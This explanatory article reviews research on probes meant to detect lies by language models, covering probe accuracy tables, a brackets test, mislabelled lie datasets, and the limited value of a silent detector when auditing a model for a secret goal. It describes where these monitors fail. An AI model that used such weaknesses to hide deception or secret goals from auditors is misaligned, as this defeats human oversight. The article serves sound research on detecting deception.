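| What the probe learned from | True answers from the normal assistant, false ones from the character | Both answers placed under the character's instructions | Brackets test |
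|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 129,776 true and false chat responses | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, including cases where the instructions demand a false answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

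Most probes score fairly well in the left-hand results, but a probe could do that just by detecting which instructions the model had received. When both answers appear under the same instructions, that is no longer possible, and two of the probes fall from 0.86 or higher to below chance.

Training on very few examples lowered scores. But the probe with by far the most training data did worst on the brackets test, so more examples of the same kind don't solve the problem. The last row shows a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on a modest set of facts, in which they deliberately made obedience and truth conflict. Its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove the confusion between the two. Its success with the characters is more encouraging. They expect other confusions to remain, and found a hint of one. On Gemma 4, the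 "Did you lie?" probe passed the brackets test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored 0.17 when both answers came under the character's instructions.

Another objection is that a model answering as a flat-earther may not be lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says in its normal role, and because false information can harm users whatever the reason for it. An auditor looking for strategic deception might prefer a probe that does not flag a model openly playing a part.

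The choice of facts in a probe's training examples seems to matter much less than how the examples set up honesty and dishonesty. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes trained on different sets of true and false statements and tested them on ten richer deception datasets. The subject of the facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in performance. More varied training data doesn't reliably improve probes either. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe on a more varied collection of instructions, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains for some models and large losses for others.

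Wrong labels also make probes harder to train and test. One public test pressures models to answer questions about dangerous science incorrectly, and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model gets the question right in harmless settings. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies, so some of those answers may have been correct. Researchers can't use labels like these to train a probe that must keep its false alarms below one in a million, or to check whether it does.

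### What a silent detector is worth before release

Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors can give auditors useful leads to follow up with other methods, which they call the weak hope. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is less than a 5% chance that it has a secret goal. They consider this far out of reach.

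As a rough calculation, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a secret goal, asks it directly, and gets a denial that the "did you lie?" probe doesn't flag. With a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and an assumed false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe would catch about 31% of lies, so the missing flag would lower the auditor's estimate only to about 7%. A probe that caught 95% of lies at the same false-alarm rate would lower it to about 0.6%. Asking the question in 20 different ways wouldn't lower the estimate much further if the weaker probe missed the lie for the same reason every time.

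The companies' own use of these tools is closer to the weak hope. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used latents mainly to examine misconduct it had already found and to pick out transcripts for people and other models to review. Latents suit this work because an investigator who starts with a suspicious transcript has already solved most of the sampling problem.

The FAR.AI article asked AI companies to be more open about how they detect deception, including whether their main constraint was speed, accuracy or the false-positive rate, and what their internal tests of honesty and deception had shown. Unlike outside researchers, a company that monitors all of its traffic has enough responses to measure a false-alarm rate of one in a million.
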